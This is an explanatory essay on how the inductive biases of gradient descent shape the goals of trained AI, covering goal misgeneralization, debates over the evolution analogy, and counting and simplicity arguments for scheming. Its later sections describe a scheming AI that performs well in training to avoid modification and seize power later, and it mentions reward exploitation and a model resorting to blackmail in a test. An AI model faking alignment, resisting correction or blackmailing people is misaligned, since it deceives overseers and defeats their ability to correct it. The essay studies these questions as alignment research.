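# Predicting the goals of trained AI from the inductive biases of gradient descent

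## Training, inductive bias and learned goals

Programmers build a modern AI system by choosing a neural network, a training procedure and a large body of data. The procedure adjusts the network until its outputs score well. Nobody specifies the resulting behaviour in full, so a central question in AI safety is what the system will pursue in situations that its training did not include. Many answers compare training to natural selection, which produced humans, or to conditioning animals with rewards. Some researchers propose dropping these comparisons and studying the training procedure itself. They focus on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it arrive at one solution rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

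### How a network acquires its behaviour

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. The adjustable numbers in those operations are its parameters. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) puts the number of parameters in modern generative models at between a billion and a trillion. Each setting of the parameters yields one function from inputs to outputs, and many different settings can yield the same function. Researchers call this many-to-one relation the parameter-function map.

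Training requires a measure of the model's error, called the loss. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from random parameters and lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it draws a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, which records how the loss on that batch would change if each parameter moved slightly. It then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

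θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. Most practitioners use Adam, a refinement that keeps running averages of past gradients and gives each parameter its own step size. No term in the rule specifies a goal. If a trained network has a goal, it is because parameters that produce that goal also lowered the loss.

Large language models are trained in stages. The first and largest stage, pretraining, uses an enormous general collection of text and produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with text about executive orders, plant-breeding treaties and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been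 through the later stages, answers in two sentences and then stops.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next and uses the same kind of loss, but on a much smaller, curated set of demonstrations, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a reward function scores them, and the updates make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from a second network trained on human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

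The training stages can repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ran fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on the model's own best outputs and then reinforcement learning again. R1's reinforcement learning took about 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Lambert reports that the share of computing power used for reinforcement learning has been growing since.

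### The parcel and the red mat

Suppose engineers train a delivery robot by reinforcement learning. In every training room the parcel lies on a red mat, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the parcel and 0 otherwise. A robot that goes to parcels and a robot that goes to red mats will earn identical reward, episode after episode. Then someone puts the parcel on the bare floor and leaves the mat in the opposite corner. Now the two robots part ways, and no amount of further training in the old rooms would have told the engineers which one they had. (The example is a variant of one by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, where an agent learns to reach doors in mazes whose doors all happen to be red.)

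Philosophers call this underdetermination, and it occurs throughout machine learning. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, point out that for any finite set of data, many functions fit it perfectly but give different outputs elsewhere. For goals, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as every reward function consistent with what the agent does in the situations it visited during training. "Go to the parcel" and "go to the red mat" both belong to the robot's set. So do stranger goals, such as "go to the parcel unless the room has a window", if no training room had one.

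Only inductive bias, not the data, can determine which solution in that set training produces. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines inductive bias as roughly whatever makes a learning process favour one solution over another, apart from the observed data. He adds that a strong enough bias can even override the data a little, so that training ends in a solution that fits slightly worse than some alternative. Engineers who notice the ambiguity can remove it by moving the parcel around, but only for the mats they have thought of.

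Every learning procedure has a bias, because a learner without one could not generalize. A restriction bias rules out some functions altogether, while a preference bias ranks the functions that remain. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment that makes it hard to believe that neural networks generalize mainly because of restriction. Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones, and ordinary networks still fitted them almost perfectly. Networks that can memorize random labels could also have fitted the true labels in ways that don't generalize. When trained on the true labels, however, they classified new images well, so some preference bias must have favored solutions that generalize.

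### Where the bias comes from

A simple calculation shows how this ranking can arise. Suppose the robot scores each spot in a room by adding one weight if a parcel is there and another if a red mat is there, then walks to the spot with the highest score. In training, the parcel and the mat always appear together, and the correct score for a spot with both is 1, so any two weights that sum to 1 fit the training data perfectly.

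If SGD starts with both weights at zero, the gradient is the same for each, so they rise together and stop at 0.5. When the parcel and the mat are then separated, the robot is indifferent between them. If the mat is large and bright, so that it enters the calculation as 3 where the parcel enters as 1, the gradient for the mat's weight is three times as large, and training ends with weights of 0.1 for the parcel and 0.3 for the mat. A bare mat then scores 0.9 and a parcel on the floor scores 0.1, so the robot goes to the mat. Adam evens out the step sizes, so in the same situation both weights end at 0.25, and the mat scores 0.75 and the parcel 0.25. If the parcel's weight had started at 1 and the mat's at 0, the loss would have been zero from the start, SGD would have changed nothing, and the robot would go only to parcels, even though the training rooms are the same in every case.

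Real networks are much more complicated, but they have the same ingredients. One is the architecture, the fixed plan of the network. Amo Alonso and Pavone explain that a plain, fully connected network treats every input alike, so it cannot use the fact that neighbouring pixels are more closely related than distant ones. Architectures for images and text build in such facts, which makes some patterns much easier to learn than others. In the toy calculation, the mat's factor of 3 played the role of the architecture.

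Inductive bias also comes from the initialization, meaning the parameters training starts from, and from the choice of optimizer, such as SGD or Adam. When a linear model like the toy robot has at least as many weights as there are data points, SGD starting from zero weights ends at the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares.

The order of the training data also matters, because each batch changes the parameters from which the next SGD step starts. This effect is hard to isolate, since one random seed commonly sets both the initial parameters and the order of experience. Seeds can matter. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), some agents' apparent preference for an object's shape over its colour depended on which colour channel of the image an agent happened to use to spot its target. But in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement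 Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found consistent behaviour across several seeds in each of their game-playing tasks, so chance does not always have a large effect.

Earlier training is another source of bias. Reinforcement learning of a language model starts from a network already trained on a great deal of human writing, and what that network has learned affects which new behaviours it can reach in a few steps. Lambert describes a view that later stages mostly draw out abilities the base model already has, though he thinks this is likely to hold only for light fine-tuning and not for the heavy reinforcement learning of frontier models. For such systems, the earlier stages may well be the most important source of bias, and they are also the source least like anything in the toy calculation.

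### What counts as a learned goal

The parcel example suggests that we can define a system's learned goal without looking inside it, as what the system pursues across situations, including those that training did not cover. We can find the robot's goal by moving the parcel and watching what the robot does.

Langosco and colleagues use a definition of this kind. They call the reward that the designers chose the intended objective, R, and the reward that the agent appears to maximize its behavioural objective, R′. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but earns little of R because it acts as if it were maximizing a different R′. *CoinRun* (2023) describes the agent as behaving like an R′-maximizer everywhere, which coincides with maximizing R only in the training environments. A robot that steers smoothly around the furniture to an empty mat shows goal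 misgeneralization, whereas one that drives into the wall because the floor is a new colour has lost its skills.

The definition is too broad. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective under it, which is to do exactly what bottle caps do. Langosco and colleagues guard against this by comparing two explanations of an observed sequence of actions. The first is that the actions come from an agent pursuing some reward function, and the second is that they come from a device following a fixed rule with no aim. The behaviour counts as goal-directed only if the first explanation gives the actions a higher probability, on average, than the second. The result therefore depends partly on which reward functions and devices seemed plausible beforehand.

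Some researchers think the behavioural definition of a goal leaves something out. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. That objective may differ from the one an observer would infer from its behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also concerns "internally-represented goals". The behavioural definition is still the one that experiments can test most directly.

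### Two comparisons and a proposal

The comparison with evolution starts from a fact about people. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, and it produced creatures that care about food, sex, friendship and love and seldom give a thought to the frequency of their genes in the population. Hubinger and colleagues offered the case as no more than "an evocative analogy". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lean on it much harder in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A squirrel hoards nuts without any grasp of winter, they argue, because selection could stumble on an instinct to hoard far more easily than on a brain that plans for spring. Human taste buds respond to sugar for a similar reason, and sweetness was a good sign of nutrition until people learned to manufacture sweets. On their account gradient descent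 also seizes on whatever most easily improves the score. The prediction is that a trained AI will pursue things that accompanied good scores in training, and that these will come apart from what its designers wanted once it has greater abilities and more options. Which things they will be is supposed to be very hard to foresee, as ice cream would have been, in the paraphrase of the book by Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*

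Conditioning suggests something more local, that reward makes an AI more likely to repeat whatever it was doing when the reward arrived, in similar circumstances. An animal that gets food after pressing a lever presses it more often, and *Biomimetic alignment*, an essay on what AI safety might borrow from biology, acknowledges that this kind of learning inspired reinforcement learning algorithms. A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin should become disposed to put rubbish in bins, but it need not come to want the reward itself. However, the delivery robot was approaching a parcel and a red mat at the same moment, and this principle doesn't predict how much the reward strengthens each tendency.

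So neither comparison settles the parcel case. The toy calculation did, because it used the inputs, the starting weights and the update rule. People who propose studying SGD directly want answers of that kind about real networks. Quintin Pope's argument for this, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), is that if we understand the mechanism behind some outcome of evolution, and AI training lacks that mechanism, then the outcome is not evidence about AI. Pope thinks AI training does lack the relevant mechanism, because evolution shaped learners that then did their own learning from scratch in every generation.

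*The Standard Analogy* (Davis, 2024) is a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia asks for research on SGD's inductive biases or on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning that applies to neural networks. She suggests that the parameter-function map favours simple functions, so that training resembles drawing random networks and keeping one that fits the data. Doomimir replies that evolution is the only known case of an outer search producing general intelligence, and that its differences from gradient descent do not affect the lesson. He grants that the shortest program that does modular arithmetic correctly on all numbers up to a googol (10 to the power of 100) would probably remain correct beyond it. But he insists that this is a claim about one training set, one test set and one search procedure, and does not justify a general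 expectation that training for something produces a system that wants it. Simplicia accepts this, but thinks researchers can learn enough about such particulars to predict how a trained system will behave and choose the training accordingly. Doomimir thinks the work she admires is far less precise than that would require.

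## The case against reasoning from evolution and conditioning

Quintin Pope objects to the evolution comparison because natural selection and SGD change different things. Natural selection changes genomes, which contain instructions for growing a brain that learns, along with some built-in rewards. A person's values form later, during their life. SGD directly changes the parameters that produce a network's behaviour. Most of the dispute since 2023 has been about how much can be concluded from this difference.

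### Pope's two-level argument

Pope gives his fullest account in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a reply to a podcast interview. He sorts the parts of any learning system into three levels.

| Level | In humans | In AI systems | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for learning | Genome | Training code | Natural selection in humans, engineers in AI |
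| Stored knowledge and habits | Connections between neurons | Parameters | Learning during life in humans, SGD in AI |
| Response to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activations (the numbers computed for one input) | The situation itself |

Natural selection acts almost entirely on the brain's learning process, not on what the brain learns. Pope allows for exceptions, such as the circuits that regulate the heartbeat and probably the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. But children do not inherit what their parents learned and have to learn it again. Human brains are therefore shaped by two levels of optimization, in which selection adjusts the learning process and the learning process adjusts the brain. SGD, by contrast, adjusts a network's parameters directly.

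Yudkowsky's favourite illustration is the human taste for ice cream, which looks like a system behaving one way in training and another way afterwards. Pope explains this differently. Ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt had more children, so selection left humans with reward circuitry that responds to those things. When a modern person eats ice cream, the circuitry fires and the person becomes more inclined to seek out ice cream. On this account, ancestral and modern humans are different learners, each trained from scratch in a different environment, whereas the worry about AI is about one system that finishes training and then meets new situations. Pope thinks two systems trained on different data will usually differ more than one system does across two settings, and that anyone who treats evolution as humanity's training will therefore expect AI to be less predictable than it is.

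He gives a similar explanation for why people are indifferent to spreading their genes. Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour reward circuitry that tied their values to that concept. But a large AI model will presumably have some concept of human values while it is still being trained.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* applies the two-level point to abilities. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become far more general and the methods that had kept it well behaved stop working. People who expect one often point to human civilization, which developed very quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope calculates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Before culture, death erased nearly all of that learning.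 If culture saves even one part in 10,000 of it, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. To cause a similar jump by this mechanism, an AI developer would have to build an inner learner, give it about a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Pope leaves open that progress could become very fast by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research or seeking out their own training data.

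We can't use the gap between genetic fitness and human desires to estimate the gap between a network's training objective and its learned goal, because the human gap arose through two levels of optimization, evolution and learning within a lifetime, and SGD has only one. The second gap could still be large. Pope thinks that training a network on an objective almost never makes the network want to maximize that objective. On his view, a language model predicts text much as water runs downhill, without looking for clever ways to do more of it. He and Yudkowsky agree that systems don't simply come to want what they were scored on, but they disagree about whether anyone can foresee what the systems will pursue instead.

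Pope concludes from the ice cream story that developers should not reward AIs for bad actions. He admits that this is hard, since developers often use learned reward functions and don't know exactly what those functions reward. The delivery robot shows that avoiding such rewards may not be enough, because its engineers never rewarded a bad action and a single, one-level training run could still make it pursue mats.

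### Replies to Pope

Pope's critics pointed out early on that although SGD edits parameters directly, no separate set of parameters holds the model's values. Gradient descent, like evolution, makes whatever small local change improves the score. One critic expected the result to be a tangle that later training would not fix. As evidence, the critic cited the difficulty of teaching a language model that has already been trained to fill gaps in the middle of a text, which a model learns easily if it practises from the start.

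The toy calculation with the robot's two weights supports the critics here. SGD's direct access to both weights made the outcome calculable, but SGD still favoured the mat when the mat was large and bright, which was not what the engineers wanted.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected to Pope's rule of inference. The rule says that once we understand the human case and find that AI lacks its mechanism, we should not use evolution to forecast AI progress, even as an illustration. Mowshowitz thinks this standard would rule out most arguments from a reference class, since any two cases differ somewhere in their mechanisms. He also imagines the opposite history, in which civilization developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously worked to spread their genes. He argues that observers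 in that world would surely worry less about AI, so our actual history must be some reason to worry more.

Pope answered that such a world is close to impossible. He argued that we should build a causal model of each process, use the evidence from one to update the variables the two models share, and see what changes in the other, rather than ask how closely the processes resemble each other. In his view, this procedure yields useful lessons from brains. They learn well without SGD, so other competitive update rules must exist, and they need far less data than a language model, so more data-efficient designs must exist too. He thinks the same procedure yields only trivial lessons from human evolution. Mowshowitz granted that he had read Pope's claim too strongly, and that if some mechanism made the human outcome nearly inevitable, people should discuss the mechanism. He added that most people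 would not find the mechanism obvious until they had seen the result.

For someone who doesn't understand how humans got their goals or how gradient descent shapes an AI's goals, the human case seems to be evidence about the goals a trained AI will have. It counts for less as understanding of the two processes improves, and the disagreement is largely over how good that understanding is.

The two also drew different conclusions from the ice cream story. Mowshowitz took little comfort in the idea that values depend on the data and conditions of each training run, because developers keep training more capable systems on new data with new techniques. Pope found this reaction baffling and asked where else a system's alignment could come from.

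Jan Kulveit disputes the biology in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* (2023). He points out that animals already passed on much of what they learned, through imitation, parental teaching, chemical signals and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches the same action, which seems more than enough for copying a parent. If animals could already pass on learning, gaining that ability cannot explain the human jump. Kulveit suspects that culture mattered as a second evolutionary search, running on many brains at once and much faster than the genetic one. He imagines that repeating one particular string of 128 bits let an ancestor cast a spell that raised fitness by 50%. The ability to copy the string might have existed for ages, but the jump would have come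 only when somebody stumbled on the string. Nobody knows whether something like this happened, so Pope's condition that we understand the mechanism is not met.

Kulveit's objection weakens Pope's account of the jump in abilities more than his account of values, because the latter requires only that genes do not carry most of what a person learns. Kulveit shares some of Pope's scepticism about drawing strong conclusions from human evolution, and remarks that evolution kept brains mostly aligned in every species except ours.

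Others find the evolutionary record reassuring. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that fitness was never the target of selection and that, to the extent the analogy holds, AIs should be much more likely to do just what they were selected for. A commenter on Kulveit's essay denied that humans had failed at evolution's objective at all, since there are about eight billion humans and at most 300,000 chimpanzees. The analogy therefore yields opposite forecasts depending on how one describes the target of selection, and it doesn't settle which description to use.

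### Ordinary facts about learning

The comparison with evolution works better for more modest predictions. A contributor to the online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists facts about machine learning that a biologist might have guessed. Networks can fit their training data too closely and fail on other data, much as a species can adapt so closely to one niche that it does badly elsewhere. A network that moves on to a new task often loses the circuits for the old one, as cave animals lose their eyes. Learning rates and mutation rates both work best across a broad middle range. Training against malicious inputs makes a network more resistant to them but usually worse overall, much as antibiotic-resistant bacteria lose out to ordinary ones when there are no antibiotics.

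A pseudonymous participant, 1a3orn, replied that people drew these parallels after the fact, and that a little knowledge of deep learning makes them redundant. Brains have been a better source of ideas, inspiring the standard networks for images and a technique in which an agent relearns from stored experiences. 1a3orn's more interesting objection is that evolution and gradient descent differ in what they can easily produce. A mutation can start a biological process of ten million successive steps as easily as a short one, provided the metabolism can support it. Gradient descent, in the usual architectures, favours shallow circuits with few successive steps. If that is right, "simple" means different things for the two processes, and intuitions about what kind of mind natural selection tends to build will not transfer to gradient descent.

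Yudkowsky claims that natural selection finds simpler solutions than gradient descent because the genome can carry so little information. Pope had no strong expectation about which would learn simpler functions if both were training the same network. Either way, he thought the comparison with human evolution was invalid because the genome specifies a learner, while the network's parameters specify what has been learned.

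One participant defended the evolution analogy by saying it was originally meant only to show that heavy selection for success at something need not produce a creature that wants that thing. One example is enough to establish this, and Pope doesn't deny it. But the example doesn't show how likely a trained AI is to want something else, or what it would want.

### When mutation amounts to gradient descent

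*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) describes more exactly how alike the two update rules are. It analyses what is arguably the simplest evolutionary procedure, which starts with one network with parameters x and loss U(x). Each step adds a small random number, drawn from a bell curve with variance σ², to each parameter. If the loss does not rise, the procedure keeps the mutant. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the mutant with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise returns to the old network. A larger β makes selection stricter.

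No step computes a gradient, but one appears in the average. When mutations are tiny, every downhill mutation survives, and an uphill one fails with a probability of about βΔU, so the steepest uphill moves fail most often. Half of all proposed mutations go uphill. Averaging over all the proposals, the mean movement per step is

−(βσ²/2)∇U(x)

This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, plus random noise. If selection is absolute, so that no harmful mutation survives, the average step still points straight downhill, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

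The result is exact only for vanishingly small mutations, though simulations by Whitelam and colleagues show that it holds approximately for larger ones. It applies to a single network, and doesn't cover populations that exchange material or mutations that rewire the network. The jitter is uniform noise, whereas the noise in SGD comes from the choice of examples. The match with noise-free gradient descent also holds only for an average over many runs, while a learned goal belongs to one run. If half the runs produced a robot that seeks parcels and half produced a robot that seeks mats, their average would describe neither robot.

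In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023), Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic start from population genetics and study a procedure that tries many random changes to the parameters on the same batch of data and keeps the best. They prove that the best change converges to the SGD step as the number of candidates goes to infinity and the size of the changes goes to zero, if the loss is smooth nearby and the gradient is not zero. This is because a small enough patch of a smooth surface is nearly a tilted plane, where the best of infinitely many short steps goes straight downhill.

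Real populations are far from this limit. By Kucharavy and colleagues' formula, a random direction in a space with only 100 parameters falls within 60 degrees of the gradient about once in 20 million draws. They also note that large learning rates are critical to how well SGD generalizes, so the limit that makes the two processes equal also removes one likely source of SGD's inductive bias.

Evolutionary methods can still work on very large networks. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of up to eight billion parameters. At each step they made 30 randomly perturbed copies of the model, scored them, and moved the parameters towards the perturbations that had scored well. The theorem by Kucharavy and colleagues does not cover this method, because it blends many candidates instead of keeping one. In one task the model had to combine given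 numbers into a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 10% to 60.5% correct, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%. Qiu and colleagues also trained models to be concise. Without an added penalty, reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward function, while the evolutionary method did not. They think this is because the evolutionary method improves the average score of many networks with similar parameters, which is harder to exploit than the score of one.

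In that experiment an evolutionary procedure acts on the middle row of Pope's table. His argument depends on where a process acts, so he can treat this as ordinary AI training. The theorems are about how a process updates, and they could hold exactly without affecting his argument, since natural selection would then be performing noisy gradient descent on genomes, which are still one level above the brain. However, the two methods acted on the same kind of parameters and differed in reward exploitation, which suggests that the update rule matters too.

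### Reward and what a network comes to want

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that an AI trained with reward does not necessarily want reward, though the comparison with conditioning can suggest that it will. In the most common reinforcement learning methods, reward is a number in the update rule that determines how strongly to reinforce the computations that led to an action. The network need not represent that number. Suppose that the robot that puts rubbish in bins gets its reward when a trainer presses a button, and that it later learns what the button does. By then it has a long history of acting on rubbish but has never acted for the sake of the button, so its training has given it no particular reason to seize the button.

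Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably goes with reward. If the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. This is the same problem as in the red mat example. Turner's argument removes the presumption in favour of reward itself, but it doesn't solve the problem because it doesn't help us choose among the other candidates.

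Turner confined the argument to methods that do not plan ahead using a model of the world, and some critics think any really capable agent will plan. He has also revised his view of language models, because they are trained on text about reinforcement learning before they undergo it. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur early in reinforcement learning and be strengthened like any others. He now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that an AI will value the reward signal for its own sake, but he still predicts that standard training will not produce this spontaneously.

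### The dispute after Yudkowsky and Soares's book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relied on the evolution comparison, and its critics returned to Pope's distinction. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the book's theory untestable. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say critics accuse them of endangering the world through their work. They object that the chapter on AI motives offers almost no experiments, only an 800-word dialogue between aliens and some stories about an imaginary company. The book's online supplement does list real incidents as signs of "alien drives", including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are thoroughly human.

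They also restate the two-level argument that evolution resembles tuning an algorithm that in turn trains a network, so its results are unsurprisingly hard to foresee. They say learning in a brain is closer to gradient descent, and its results are often predictable. For example, a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very likely think so too. They conclude that "you do get what you train for".

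Commenters objected that a logical argument can be sound before there is any system to test it on, and that some dangerous strategies may appear only in AIs capable enough to carry them out. Both points are fair, but they defend reasoning ahead of the data and don't make the evolution comparison more precise. The theory of "human drives" is not much more precise. A model trained on human writing will mostly misbehave in ways that some human has written about, so nearly any incident fits the theory afterwards. Neither side's theory predicts which of several human-like goals a given training run will produce, and "you do get what you train for" doesn't help engineers who have trained for parcels and mats at once.

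Another critic of the book proposed comparing AI training to selective breeding instead of natural selection. Breeders choose the animals' surroundings and decide which of them reproduce, much as AI developers choose the data and the rewards. This makes dogs the relevant example. Dogs have lower baseline levels of stress hormones than wolves and respond strongly to human faces, and unprovoked attacks come mostly from breeds that people selected for aggression. The comparison also raises a concern, because a superintelligent dog might prefer a world full of ideal owners to one that suited actual humans.

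A comparison with selective breeding captures developers' control over what they reward, which a comparison with human learning misses because nobody picks the rewards built into a brain. But breeders work on genomes and have to wait for useful variation to appear, so Pope's objection applies to dog breeding as much as to human evolution. The proposal includes three caveats: gradient descent is much finer-grained than breeding; fine-tuned language models sometimes change character broadly after narrow training, which humans typically don't; and no comparison can replace studying gradient descent itself.

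### Stand-ins in the study of SGD

Researchers who study SGD directly also reason about it through other processes, because SGD on a large network is too complicated to analyse whole. Their simpler substitutes include descent in infinitely small steps and networks of infinite width. The most important substitute here is the random sampling that Simplicia invoked in *The Standard Analogy*. No one builds a language model by drawing random networks until one fits the data. In one respect random sampling is even less like SGD than evolution is, because evolution and SGD both improve step by step from their current state.

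The difference is that researchers can check this stand-in. They can take one small network and one data set, draw random parameter settings until some of them fit, train other copies with SGD, and compare how often each function turns up. The two procedures share the architecture, the data and the parameter-function map, which are the kind of common variables that Pope asks for. Human evolution shares none of these with a language model, and nobody can run it again with one thing altered. (Pope made a related demand of arguments that count possible goals, in an essay with Nora Belrose.)

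The check works only on small networks or with further approximations, because random draws of parameters almost never fit a large data set. Applying its results to large networks therefore requires a separate argument. The check also starts from random parameters, whereas the reinforcement learning that might give a language model its goals starts from a network already trained on a large amount of text. The proposal to study SGD directly then also relies on reasoning from one case to another, as the arguments from evolution and conditioning do.

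A participant in *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* asked defenders of the analogy whether gradient descent might affect inductive bias less than the parameter-function map does. If so, the resemblance between mutation and gradient steps would count for little, and random sampling of parameters would capture most of what determines which goal a network learns. If the path that SGD takes matters more, a theory built on random sampling leaves out what it was meant to explain.

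## Arguments that count possible goals

A well-known argument about AI goals holds that most of the goals a capable AI could have while doing well in training are goals its designers would not want, so training will probably produce one of those. Both its defenders and its critics call this a counting argument. If we draw random networks until one fits the data, the probability of a solution also depends on a count, the number of parameter settings that produce it, but the counting argument does not involve drawing any networks.

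The most discussed version is about scheming. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith uses the word for an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible over all time, and understands how its developers train it. If it starts making paperclips right away, further training may change what it wants. So it does whatever earns reward until nobody can modify it, and then makes paperclips. Testing its behaviour would not expose it, because it would behave well on the tests.

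Carlsmith puts the probability of this outcome at about 25%. He assumes that developers use ordinary methods to train the model on long and varied real-world tasks, and that the model pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human.

### The strict argument and the hazy one

Carlsmith asks which models would score well if developers rewarded them for collecting gold coins during each training episode. A model whose goal is gold coins would, and so would one whose goal is reward for its own sake or something that nearly always comes with gold coins. Each of these models needs a fairly specific goal, but a schemer's goal could be paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of them would give it the same reason to collect coins for now. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers among the models that score well and, other things equal,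 we should expect SGD to produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

He doesn't accept it as it stands, because the conclusion follows only if SGD is about equally likely to arrive at each of the models counted. Suppose we want to guess where Bob ate, and his neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob much prefers Mexican food, we can't infer much from the ratio. SGD might likewise be biased for or against schemers as a class.

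A large ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals can also be easier to overcome than it looks. Factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Carlsmith uses a made-up ratio of 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If one step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps of pressure against scheming would cancel that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. But this works only if something in the gradient distinguishes schemers from other models, and by assumption they all collect the coins.

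Carlsmith is persuaded more by a vaguer argument, which he calls the hazy counting argument and admits is unprincipled. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still get high reward, so without a strong account of why training would avoid this, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters in this argument. Carlsmith doesn't give the same weight to the possibility that a model behaves well because it wants its developers to get raises, since only one odd goal leads to it.

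### Simple goals

Another argument for expecting schemers is based on simplicity bias. If SGD tends towards simple solutions, a schemer has an advantage because it can have almost any goal, including a very simple one, whereas a model that wants what its designers want needs a goal as complicated as theirs.

The simplicity argument depends on how simplicity is measured. Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, measures a network's simplicity by the length of the program needed to reproduce its algorithm. That length varies with the programming language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses for the algorithm, since any it saves can go towards earning more reward. He also warns against using "simple" to mean merely "probable". For example, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", and calling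 it simpler adds nothing. If schemers are simple only in this sense, the simplicity argument just restates the counting argument.

Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a simple goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters spends at most 1% of them on concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most 999,999, or about a millionth of the network. This overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty in order to fake it. It would save only on the extra parameters needed to turn a concept it already has into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but it is hardly more complicated to pursue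 for someone who understands both.

Scheming also takes extra thinking, which counts against this small advantage. The schemer has to work out why reward serves its real goal and keep checking for a chance to defect. Carlsmith guesses that this extra thinking matters more than the simplicity of the goal, although both may be negligible compared with everything else that affects training. He also doubts that the usual explanation of simplicity bias applies to goals. Simple hypotheses often predict well because the world contains simple patterns, but there is no true goal in the world for a simple goal to match.

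### The overfitting parody

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered Carlsmith with a parody. A network overfits when it fits the training examples but fails on new cases. It can do almost anything on those cases, whereas a network that generalizes has to get them right and so needs a fairly specific function. By the parody's reasoning, we should expect SGD to produce networks that overfit, because there are more ways to overfit than to generalize. Many researchers did once expect this of models with more parameters than data points.

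Belrose and Pope use the example of a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10^8 possible inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^(10^8) functions from inputs to answers, a number with about 430 million digits. Of these functions, 19,999^(10^8 − 992) give the right answer on all 992 training problems, which is still a number with about 430 million digits. Only one of them adds correctly on every input. Belrose and Pope tried to compute the share that would get more than half of the unseen problems right, and their software rounded it to zero. A binomial approximation puts it at about one in 10^185,000,000, yet trained networks do generalize to new addition problems.

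Real networks can represent the bad functions, as the experiment with random labels suggested. Tom Goldstein and colleagues confirmed this by adding a term to the loss that rewarded a network for failing on held-out examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5%, and many of the bad networks lay close to its solution in parameter space. Wider networks usually generalize better in practice, whereas the parody implies that they should generalize worse because they can represent more functions.

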